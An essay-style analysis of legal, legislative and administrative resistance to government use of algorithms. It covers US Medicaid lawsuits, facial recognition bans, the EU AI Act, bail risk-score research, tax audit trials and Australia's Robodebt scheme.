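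In Arkansas, the plaintiffs stopped one algorithm and then had to fight its replacement. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people would receive from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously decided this. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, the state could not easily return to the old method because federal officials had approved the revised programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

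Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, sued in federal court that May. One plaintiff's son had used the programme to hire aides to care for her 46 hours a week, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Justia's court record, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, shows that she won her claim that the state had given her inadequate notice but lost her claim about ascertainable standards, meaning benefit criteria that people can find out.

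A separate case in a state court ended the algorithm's use. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given the public adequate notice before applying the formula to about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). Griffen banned it until the department adopted rules for it under state law. The ruling did not require the state to go back to nurses' judgment, and the state did not do so. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the first system, its 2019 replacement was technically simpler but still used algorithms. The first system had cut people's hours, but the second classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal. The advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

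Idaho's case has lasted even longer. Adults with developmental disabilities sued in January 2012 after the state cut their Medicaid budgets. The state called its reasons trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them (*K.W. v. Armstrong*). Ritchie Eppink, one of their lawyers, told the US Senate that the families obtained the algorithms only through litigation (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated the plaintiffs' right to due process. By the time they reached a settlement, their lawyers had spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts, according to Johnson and colleagues.

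The settlement required a new tool, which the parties hoped to have by 2019. The judge later set a deadline of June 2022, which the state missed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill recounts in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) that a working group, which included the plaintiffs' own lawyers, compared three assessments and the state chose one. It seems nobody thought to ask whether people could see the manual. When the plaintiffs did ask, the publisher refused. Winmill ruled that the state could not keep the manual secret, and the publisher ended its work with Idaho. An agency looking for a replacement should settle whether people can see the manual before it signs a contract, or the new system may be opaque too.

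In March 2025 Winmill held the state health department in contempt, mainly because it had delayed the new tool on its own initiative instead of asking for more time. The old tool was still in use nine years after the ruling against it. The penalty was modest. The state had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring, on top of an earlier award of $115,380. Winmill thought the department had made serious efforts, and he refused to impose stronger interim protections because they might delay the replacement further. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" that aim to reform whole departments.

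The delay has affected care providers too. They had changed their businesses to offer new services under the planned system, and the state gave them a temporary rate that included money meant for those services. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the state as "back to square one" by January 2026 and suggested removing that money. Together with a general 4% cut, this would leave providers' rates 10% lower than in September 2025.

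Johnson and colleagues describe the Idaho campaign as a success, and for the plaintiffs it partly was. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* states that their budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011 while the state develops a new model. According to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*, the injunction that stopped the cuts is worth about $30 million a year to a group of about 4,000 people. The lawsuit has therefore prevented much of the harm but has not yet removed the tool. A judge can order a state to stop cutting budgets far more easily than make it build a fair way of setting them.

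### When lawmakers decide

A ban can cover every product of a certain kind, including those an agency has not yet bought, without proof that a particular system harmed a particular person. Somerville, Massachusetts, forbade city employees to use facial recognition before the city had adopted it. Redden and colleagues counted 13 US cities that had banned the technology by 2020 because of concerns about bias and inaccuracy.

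Johnson and colleagues conclude that passing such a ban takes far less time and money than asking a court to apply older laws. That comparison understates what a ban requires if it leaves out the work before the vote. Redden and colleagues found that civil society groups had campaigned for years before councils acted. Police unions and conservative groups have also paid lobbyists to oppose bans. Still, a successful campaign can benefit everyone in the city, whereas a court may limit its remedy to the parties or to one program.

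Bans have proved easier to pass than to maintain. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council voted to allow it in investigations of violent crime. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring police forces to run searches for them. A council can repeal a ban by the same kind of vote that created it, and a ban on one city's police does not stop a company from selling to the next city. For a ban to work, someone outside the police also needs to check whether officers obey it.

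### Past decisions and compensation

Abandoning a system does not undo the decisions already made with it. Johnson and colleagues found that when owners dropped an algorithm after using it, they usually did not reconsider its past results. For example, employers did not look again at rejected applications, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations.

The British exam boards and the state of Idaho were exceptions because each had an obvious figure to restore, the teacher's grade in one case and the person's earlier budget in the other. Correcting a fraud investigation is harder, because officials may have to work out what they would have done if the system had never flagged the person. An agency that wants to be able to correct its mistakes should therefore record what the algorithm recommended in each case and what would have happened without it.

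Compensation is rarer still. In 2023 Arkansas paid $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people who had gone without care for several months. Each received $120,000, and Legal Aid received $100,000 for its expenses, as Albarado (2023) reported in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*. The state also had to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 participants, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). The plaintiffs had sued in 2019 over the later cuts, so the settlement is not evidence that the state compensated anyone for the algorithm that Judge Griffen stopped in 2018, although Johnson and colleagues treat it as such.

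In the Dutch SyRI case, the court awarded legal costs but no damages. Johnson and colleagues write that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of fraud, but those payments came from the separate childcare benefits scandal.

Suppliers seldom pay anything when a government abandons their product, and they may go on selling it elsewhere, sometimes under another name. A government could write contracts that make the supplier share the cost of correcting decisions if a court finds the system unlawful.

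People who sue also need to decide early what they want besides an order to stop the system. The SyRI claimants asked for the destruction of all personal data the government had collected for the system. The Hague District Court found this request too general, and too dependent on individual circumstances for a collective lawsuit. A narrower demand, such as a letter to everyone the system had flagged and a fresh review for anyone who asked, might have had a better chance.

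## Whether resistance can cover every kind of public decision

Danaher doubts only that resistance can succeed across the whole range of public decisions, so individual successes do not refute him, however many there are. Missouri dropped its home-care algorithm before using it, and Somerville banned facial recognition before adopting it. But a government that can reject any one system may still be unable to keep algorithms out of all its decisions.

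### Ubiquity and hiddenness

Danaher's first obstacle to resistance is ubiquity, because people need phones, payment cards and other data-producing devices to live and work. His second is hiddenness, which means that people stop noticing what a familiar device makes possible, not that somebody has concealed a program. He expected both obstacles to grow as the devices got smaller.

The ubiquity of data is a bigger problem for Morozov's boycott, which tries to cut off the data, than for a ban on using the data in a particular decision. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) describes how Clearview collected pictures from social media and sold police a facial recognition system built on them, reportedly now in use in at least 600 jurisdictions. A city can forbid its police to search those pictures, even though it could not have stopped people from posting them. But a banned system would be easy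 to rebuild, because the data would still be there.

The spread of algorithms has become a more serious problem for resistance since 2016, because their use is now harder to detect. When Danaher wrote, an agency that wanted an algorithm usually had to build or buy one, so journalists could look for a budget line or a contract. Now any official with a web browser can ask a general-purpose AI model such as ChatGPT to summarise a case file, rank applicants or draft a refusal letter. The agency need not buy anything, and the official's manager may not know.

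### Administrative decisions

Governments use AI mostly for administration. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper for a New Zealand think tank, cites an analysis of 250 European cases in which governments used AI mainly to deliver services and, second, for internal management. Few cases involved policy decisions. But delivering a service can include deciding who gets it, and the paper's examples range from chatbots that answer the public's questions to predictive policing and rulings on benefit claims.

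Ministers, agency heads and legislators, among others, have the power to stop an administrative system. Courts have less power to do so than one might expect, at least in the United States. Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, points out that a challenge to one benefits decision may correct that decision but does little about a fault in the system. American law also keeps judges from reviewing most choices about whom to investigate, so that they do not second-guess an agency's priorities. A taxpayer who objected to an audit algorithm might therefore find it harder to get a hearing than someone whose benefits an algorithm had cut.

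With effort, people can usually find out about a dedicated system from contracts, audits or lawsuits, but informal use is harder to trace. The British government reported in June 2025 that 20,000 civil servants had tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and thought it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That was an official trial, so it did not measure how many other officials were using chatbots on their own phones. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, consults AI models for a second opinion, which the public knows only because he mentioned it to a newspaper in 2025.

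Rules on purchasing cannot close this gap. According to Henderson and Scrimgeour, the US Office of Management and Budget gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies to include certain standards in contracts for language models. These standards apply to the models an agency buys. An agency can also block chatbots on its own computers, but a caseworker can photograph a file and upload it from a phone.

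### Legislative decisions

Legislators and their staff can use AI models to draft bills, write speeches and summarise evidence. Usually only the legislature itself could stop this, because courts generally review a law's content, not how it was drafted.

The US House of Representatives tried resistance in March 2024, when it barred staff from using Copilot out of concern that the tool would leak data. In September 2025 its leaders announced that up to 6,000 staff would get licences for it. Because the House had banned the tool over security, not over doubts about the legitimacy of laws drafted with AI, it could lift the ban once it was satisfied that the data were safe.

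Outsiders may learn of such use only if a legislator admits to it. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed the bill, and he revealed ChatGPT's role only after it became law.

This did not obviously make the law less legitimate. The councillors could read the bill, amend it or vote it down, and residents can read it now. An unexplained audit score gives people none of these opportunities. AI may limit participation more at an earlier stage, when someone decides which opinions reach the people in charge. In 2025 the Scottish Government tested a British government tool called Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 replies to a consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. Someone who had replied could not tell from the summary whether the tool had put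 their reply under the right theme, or whether anyone had read it.

### Judicial decisions

Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing, and judges consult them on bail, sentencing and parole. A legislature can ban these scores fairly easily, because it can name the banned use in a statute. The defence will often know that a score exists, even if nobody can explain it.

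General-purpose models are much harder to control. A judge or clerk can use one to research the law or draft an opinion, and the opinion will bear only the judge's name. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of the judges, prosecutors and other court professionals who responded had used AI tools for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. The respondents were not a random sample, and usage has very likely grown since.

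In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that people in their chambers had used ChatGPT and Perplexity in preparing rulings that the judges later withdrew. The use came to light because lawyers in the cases noticed errors. As models make fewer such errors, their use will become harder to detect and more tempting, so a ban will become harder to enforce.

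Senior judges can issue rules for their courts, and appeal courts can overturn badly reasoned decisions. But a minister who sent inspectors to read judges' drafts would threaten judicial independence, and most people would think that worse than a judge using a chatbot without disclosing it. Resistance in the judiciary therefore depends heavily on judges policing themselves.

### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

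An agency that has just bought a system still has the people who did the work before, but a few years later it may not. The IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff and plans to rely more on AI, so a court that banned its selection software in 2030 would be returning the agency to a method that few of its staff remembered. For some work there may never have been a human alternative. Henderson and Scrimgeour quote a US government guide which concludes that agencies could never hire enough people to read all the documents they hold.

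Resistance is also harder when agencies share systems. Henderson and Scrimgeour argue that governments are moving from isolated experiments to connected infrastructure, in which identity checks, pooled data, algorithms and public websites depend on one another. An agency can switch off a program that only it uses. But if a dozen services rely on the program to match people's records, the agency would first have to find all of them a replacement, and other departments would have good reason to object.

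Suppliers are another source of dependence. If only the supplier understands a system, the government will struggle to change or leave it. Henderson and Scrimgeour recommend contracts that give agencies the right to inspect a model and to move it, with its data, to another supplier. Those rights would help an agency leave a bad supplier, but they would do little for one that wanted to stop using algorithms for the task, because it would still need trained staff to take over.

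Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. A state may have full legal authority over a system but lack the technical means to inspect it or enforce its own rules. They think the problem is often worst in poorer countries, where governments depend on infrastructure they do not control and have fewer technical and legal resources than the organisations they are trying to regulate. Such a government may be able to pass a ban easily but not enforce it.

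Systems that governments have abandoned also come back. Suppliers sell them to other customers, and Arkansas replaced one care algorithm with another. After the Hague court ended SyRI, the Dutch parliament considered a new law, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", on sharing data between public bodies and private partners. The court's ruling had not excluded such a law, and the Senate passed it in 2024.

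### Where governments have said no

The European Union has gone furthest in banning whole categories of AI use. Its AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025. One is social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment). Another is police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The bans apply in every member state and cover future systems as well as existing ones.

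It is too early to judge whether they work. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) recorded no formal enforcement by April 2026 and listed August 2026 as the date when national authorities would gain powers to check and fine. The lack of cases could mean that agencies were obeying the law, or that nobody was checking whether they did.

Amendments in July 2026 extended the bans to "nudifier" apps and systems that generate sexual images of children, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The amendments did not extend the bans to public decisions, and they gave governments more time to meet the rules for the systems they use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for many "high-risk" systems will begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.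 PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists law enforcement and border management among the areas affected. The high-risk category also includes tools that decide on public benefits or help judges to interpret the law. The EU has therefore chosen to resist a short list of practices and accommodate everything else, and it has delayed many of the duties that accommodation involves.

Britain made two reversals in 2026 that looked like victories for resistance. In July a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, said Burnham would shelve his predecessor's plan for a national digital identity scheme. Nearly three million people had signed a petition against the plan, and critics feared the scheme would make surveillance easier. The government also had a financial motive, since the projected cost was £1.8 billion over three years, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps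 controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). An earlier identity card scheme had ended in 2011, and ministers proposed another about 14 years later.

The second reversal, on access to benefit claimants' bank accounts, was much narrower than the headlines suggested. Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, reported on 9 November that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) see the savings of people applying for universal credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Jeffery (2026), in *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending*, criticised the decision and described the plan as a way to stop people with more than £16,000 in savings from collecting the benefit.

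That same day, however, a minister told Parliament that the DWP was still testing another set of bank checks, the Eligibility Verification Measure, before using it more widely (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Under this measure, banks search the accounts of people who already receive certain benefits for signs that they may not qualify. The government will not publish the full list of signs, but one of the two it has disclosed is having more than £16,000 in savings while claiming universal credit, according to Which?'s *Can the DWP check your bank account?* A campaigner who read only about the reversal might not realise that the government is still developing very similar checks.

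Both reversals are also weaker evidence than a cancelled decision system would be, because identity cards and bank checks only supply data. Employers must still check that new workers have the right to work in Britain. The DWP promises in its *EVM factsheet* that a human will always be involved in any decision that may affect someone's benefits. Cutting off a source of data can make an algorithm less useful, but officials may find the same facts elsewhere.

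The Guardian reported in January 2025 that British officials had also dropped at least six AI prototypes for the benefits system, including one meant to speed up disability payments and another to help job centre staff. Officials had struggled to make them reliable enough to use widely. The prototypes were easy to withdraw because no claimant or caseworker yet depended on them. The newspaper had to use freedom of information requests to learn of the decision, so a government may reject an algorithm without telling the public.

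### What public registers leave out

People can't resist a system they don't know exists, and some governments now publish registers of the systems they use. Canada's register covers 400 uses of AI in federal institutions. Britain made such records compulsory for government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025.

The IRS's list shows roughly how much a list can miss. The agency reported 10 uses in August 2022, and GAO found that it later added 43 that dated from before then. If those 53 were all it had at the time, its first list contained fewer than a fifth of them.

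A better register would still leave gaps. It can list the software an agency knows it has, but not the chatbot a caseworker opens at home. An entry may also reveal little. Anyone can learn that the DWP's bank checks exist, and which benefits they cover, without learning every sign that could cause a bank to flag an account. Engin and colleagues add that a regulator can order a system's owner to be transparent but may be unable to tell whether the owner has complied.

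Registers are still worth having for large, dedicated systems, which are the most likely to affect thousands of people in the same way. They would be more useful to campaigners if they included planned systems and prototypes, because those are the easiest to stop.

### What resistance can achieve

General resistance looks infeasible, partly because of informal use and partly because lawmakers would have to define what they were banning. Engstrom points out that a definition limited to advanced machine learning would miss other worrying kinds of automation, many of them simple tools that governments have used for decades, while a broad definition would cover nearly everything a modern government does. For example, a law against "algorithms in public decisions" could apply to the formula in a pension statute.

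Resisting algorithms by category is more realistic than resisting them in every public decision. Engstrom thinks lawmakers can draft workable rules for a well-defined technology, such as facial recognition, or a specific use, such as bail scores. A ban also needs someone outside the agency who can detect a breach. Police who search a face database leave records that an inspector could demand, but a judge who asks a chatbot for advice may leave none. Bans are therefore likely to work better against systems that agencies run than against tools that individual officials start using on their own.

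Lawmakers can address that second problem by regulating the decision instead of the tool. Engin and colleagues argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however good the machine's output. A legislature could require a judge to give her own reasons and defend them on appeal. This would make it risky for her to rely on an answer she could not explain, though it would not catch her using a model in secret. This approach is close to accommodation, since it lets the judge use a model as long as she takes responsibility for the decision.

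Every other kind of decision can still be resisted case by case, and Engstrom expects most American disputes to be handled this way, through lawsuits under existing law. But case-by-case resistance is unlikely to keep up with adoption. Redden and colleagues found 61 stopped systems, while Canada's federal register alone lists 400 uses. The two counts cover different years and kinds of system, so they show only a difference in scale. Campaigners will have to choose their cases, and they have the best chance against a system that few services depend on yet, where the staff who used to do the work are still there.

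## Estimating what refusal costs in results

Danaher's main doubt about resistance is that it can make results worse, as when a tax agency gives up an algorithm that finds evaders its auditors would miss. Danaher calls such benefits "not hypothetical" because algorithms have already made better predictions than human experts in certain fields. But much of the research behind that claim predates modern machine learning and concerns medicine and psychology. A government can learn what it would lose by refusing a particular system only by comparing the system's results with those of whatever it would do instead.

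### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he collected about twenty studies that tested experts against simple statistical rules. The experts read a file or interviewed someone, then predicted, for example, whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do at college. The rules combined a few facts with fixed weights. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

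Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The rules' advantage was greater when the experts had interviewed the person. Rules probably do better partly because they give the same fact the same weight every time, unlike a tired or hurried expert.

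This history supports Danaher less than it appears to. Rules and experts performed about equally well in a large share of the studies. Many of the rules were also simple enough to write on a card, so they are evidence for using formulas, but not opaque ones. A tax agency that chose a short published formula over a machine-learning model might keep much of the benefit.

Meehl also described a case in which human judgement should override a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he usually does, but a friend knows that he has just broken his leg. Experts tend to see such exceptions too often, which is one reason their exceptions can make predictions worse. But software that has nowhere to record an exception will also make mistakes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, recounts how an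 assessor for a home-care system, required to record whether a person had any foot problems, entered none because the person was an amputee.

### What an algorithm could achieve in bail decisions

Researchers have studied pretrial release more closely than almost any other public decision. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant until the trial. The decision depends partly on a prediction of whether the defendant will come back to court, and the court later finds out whether the people it released did.

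Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on some of the cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, and tested it on others. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed a court date.

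The main difficulty was that nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers partly solved this by comparing judges. Cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, but some judges release many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and used the model to select which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched the stricter judges'. The model's selections prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' had.

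In their best-known simulation, the researchers replaced the judges' decisions with the model's ranking. This cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. The simulation assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed people for good reasons not in the records, the true gain would be smaller, although the researchers still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions.

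On these figures, a city that refuses the model keeps many people in jail unnecessarily. But the figures describe a court in which the model decides, whereas courts that use risk scores generally give them to a judge, who may ignore them.

### What happened when judges received scores

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly and judges gradually went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences went up a little instead of down.

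In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges saw risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges have long regarded young people as less to blame, so they were lenient towards young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend.

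This also casts doubt on some of the predicted gain in New York. If a judge releases a risky nineteen-year-old so that he can finish school, the simulation counts the release as a mistake, but the judge may have knowingly accepted the risk.

Other changes in Kentucky and Virginia could have influenced those results, so a randomised trial is better evidence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believe was the first real-world trial of algorithmic risk scores with judges. In a random selection of cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score, and a recommendation. The judge decided the other cases without them. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to how defendants behaved afterwards.

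*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Dane County data and found that the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate in deciding who needed cash bail, and that following them automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. A language model also did worse than the judge, but it was a 2024 model, far weaker than current ones.

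*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is more favourable to algorithms. In the court system it studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

The two findings are compatible. They come from different courts and algorithms, and the Wisconsin analysis counted cash bail as an error when the defendant would have caused no trouble. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

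A newer trial in Utah may help show when a judge is right to depart from a score. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that Utah's judges make the first release decision from files alone. In most courts, judges can also notice things about a defendant that no dataset contains. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other material that the Utah judges had read, so they can look for the judges' reasons in the same documents.

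Differences between the tools also help to explain why the gains predicted for New York have not appeared elsewhere. Kleinberg's model combined many decision trees, and nobody could work through it by hand. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, such as age and previous convictions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) looked for better scoring rules for Dane County that would keep this transparency. The PSA trials can therefore estimate what a court loses by refusing a score it can explain, but not what it would lose by refusing a more powerful model that it cannot explain.

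A court that plans to leave judges free to decide would probably lose little by refusing a score like the PSA. To come close to the simulated gains, it might have to require judges to follow a model, and defendants would then lose most of the human decision that Danaher wants to preserve. Quoting the 24.7% figure in support of a system that judges can ignore would be misleading.

### Tax audits and child protection

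Danaher's own example has now had a large field test, in which the algorithm did worse than human inspectors. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than those they had chosen, and that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion. The algorithm did not reduce corruption either. The paper estimates that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The data were limited, and the inspectors had expertise that the algorithm could not replace.

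A tax agency with better records might get better results from a model. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2022) studied audits of Italian sole traders and estimated that replacing the least productive 10% with audits chosen by a model could detect up to 38% more evasion. Like the New York bail estimate, this is a simulation, so it doesn't show whether Italian auditors would pursue the model's choices as willingly as their own.

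Algorithms sometimes improve results. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with American child protection teams that decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. When the teams could see a risk score, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. This was not because the teams followed the score more closely. The researchers suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other details of the report.

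Because results vary this much, an agency cannot assume that refusing the system would mean giving up the gains another agency made. It would learn more from its own trial, using the system in randomly chosen offices or cases and comparing the results with those of its existing method.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A benefits agency uses an algorithm to flag 5,000 claims for investigation. A share of them, p, are truly wrong, and the rest are correct. Each correct flag gains the agency an amount g, and each mistaken flag does harm h to the claimant, such as lost time, anxiety and delayed payments. The average net value of a flag is:

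pg − (1 − p)h

Suppose that g is 3,000 and h is 400, in any currency.

| Share of flags that are right (p) | Gain from correct flags | Harm from mistaken flags | Net value per flag | Net value of 5,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3,000,000 | 1,600,000 | +280 | +1,400,000 |
| 0.05 | 750,000 | 1,900,000 | −230 | −1,150,000 |

The system breaks even when p is about 0.12. The result also depends heavily on h, the harm of a mistaken flag, which agencies seldom measure. With p at 0.20, the net value turns negative once h exceeds 750.

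The cost of refusing the system is its total value minus the value of what the agency would achieve without it. Suppose that the agency's staff could choose 5,000 claims themselves and be right 15% of the time. Their flags would be worth 110 each, which is 170 less than the algorithm's. By refusing the algorithm, the agency would therefore lose 850,000 rather than the full 1,400,000.

The formula leaves out the price of the software and staff, the wrong claims that nobody flags, and any deterrent effect on other claimants. It also assumes that an investigation always finds the truth. An average value for h can hide a few people who lose their homes among thousands who lose an afternoon. The formula also combines the government's gains and the claimants' losses as if both fell to the same person. Most of g may be money transferred from claimants to the treasury rather than new wealth.

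The formula also omits the loss of legitimacy when claimants cannot understand why the agency flagged them. On Danaher's mixed account, a legislator would have to weigh that loss separately. The calculation is still useful because the agency has to state p and h to do it, and a critic can then ask how the agency knows them.

### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that many of these gains exist. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they criticise the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and to decide how to treat them based on those predictions. They examined eight prominent systems, including COMPAS, and found that the same seven objections applied to each. Two concern unequal accuracy between groups and the difficulty of contesting a decision, while the other five directly concern results.

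A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing and jail her, although she would have come if someone had reminded her. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports that in New York City, a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates by 13% and text messages reduced them by 21%. The people in these studies faced minor charges, so the figures are not directly comparable with Kleinberg's 24.7%. But the city got these results without ranking anyone by risk or jailing more people.

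The available data may also measure the wrong thing. Courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. A model can also become inaccurate when an agency uses it in a new place, when the population changes, or when people learn which factors it uses and adjust their behaviour.

The remaining objection is that lives are hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020), 160 teams used thousands of facts about children and their families to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple one with four variables.

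Predictions can be accurate without improving results much. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that Wisconsin's early warning system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently using information about schools and districts, without scoring individual students.

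Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system of this kind is not harmful before anyone uses it. Chomanski similarly holds that a government must justify using a system people cannot understand, but Wang and colleagues' position also applies to simple models.

Defenders of prediction can reply that some decisions need a forecast whatever else the government does. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare a rain dance with an umbrella. A rain dance is only worth doing if dancing causes rain, but to decide whether to take an umbrella, you only need to know how likely rain is. Bail is partly like the umbrella decision. Reminders will prevent some missed hearings, but judges will still have to decide about defendants who might flee or hurt someone, and without a model they have to guess how likely that is.

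Defenders can also point out that a poor prediction may still be better than an official's. The studies by Meehl and Grove lend this reply some support. Barocas and Narayanan, who wrote the predictive optimisation paper with Wang and Kapoor, respond in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that machine learning often replaces a bureaucracy, not one person's private judgement. Bureaucracies have rules, give reasons and hear appeals because individual officials are unreliable. An agency that compares its model only with an unaided official leaves out those protections, which may correct mistakes.

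That answer works well for benefits and child protection, where several people usually handle a case, but it is less convincing for a first bail decision, which a single judge may make in minutes. The wider critique is most persuasive when a government could prevent the predicted event more cheaply, or has tested a model only on past records, and least persuasive when somebody has to make the prediction anyway and a trial has shown that the model helps.

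### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to produce large savings but made a loss. It used a simple kind of automation, in which a computer applies a rule that people have written, and did not involve machine learning or predicting anyone's future.

The Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period to estimate their income for each fortnight. It then compared this estimate with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who did not supply enough information owed a debt.

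Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six months. She correctly reported that she had no income while claiming. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000.

Officials had good evidence that this method was wrong before they began. In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared debts based on averaging with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

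When it budgeted for the scheme, the government also underestimated how many recipients would not respond. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% did not reply when the department tried to contact them. This should have worried officials, since the scheme relied on recipients to correct its mistakes. A written briefing on the pilot for the head of the department was drafted but never finalised.

In terms of the worked example, the department did not know p. It announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% the error rate. The true error rate was probably higher, because averaging had produced some of those debts. The department was therefore using the scheme's own output as evidence that the scheme was right.

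The first package of measures in 2015 was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. AAP's *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the total promised savings at A$4.7 billion. The royal commission estimated that the scheme had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out these figures at *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* in July 2023.

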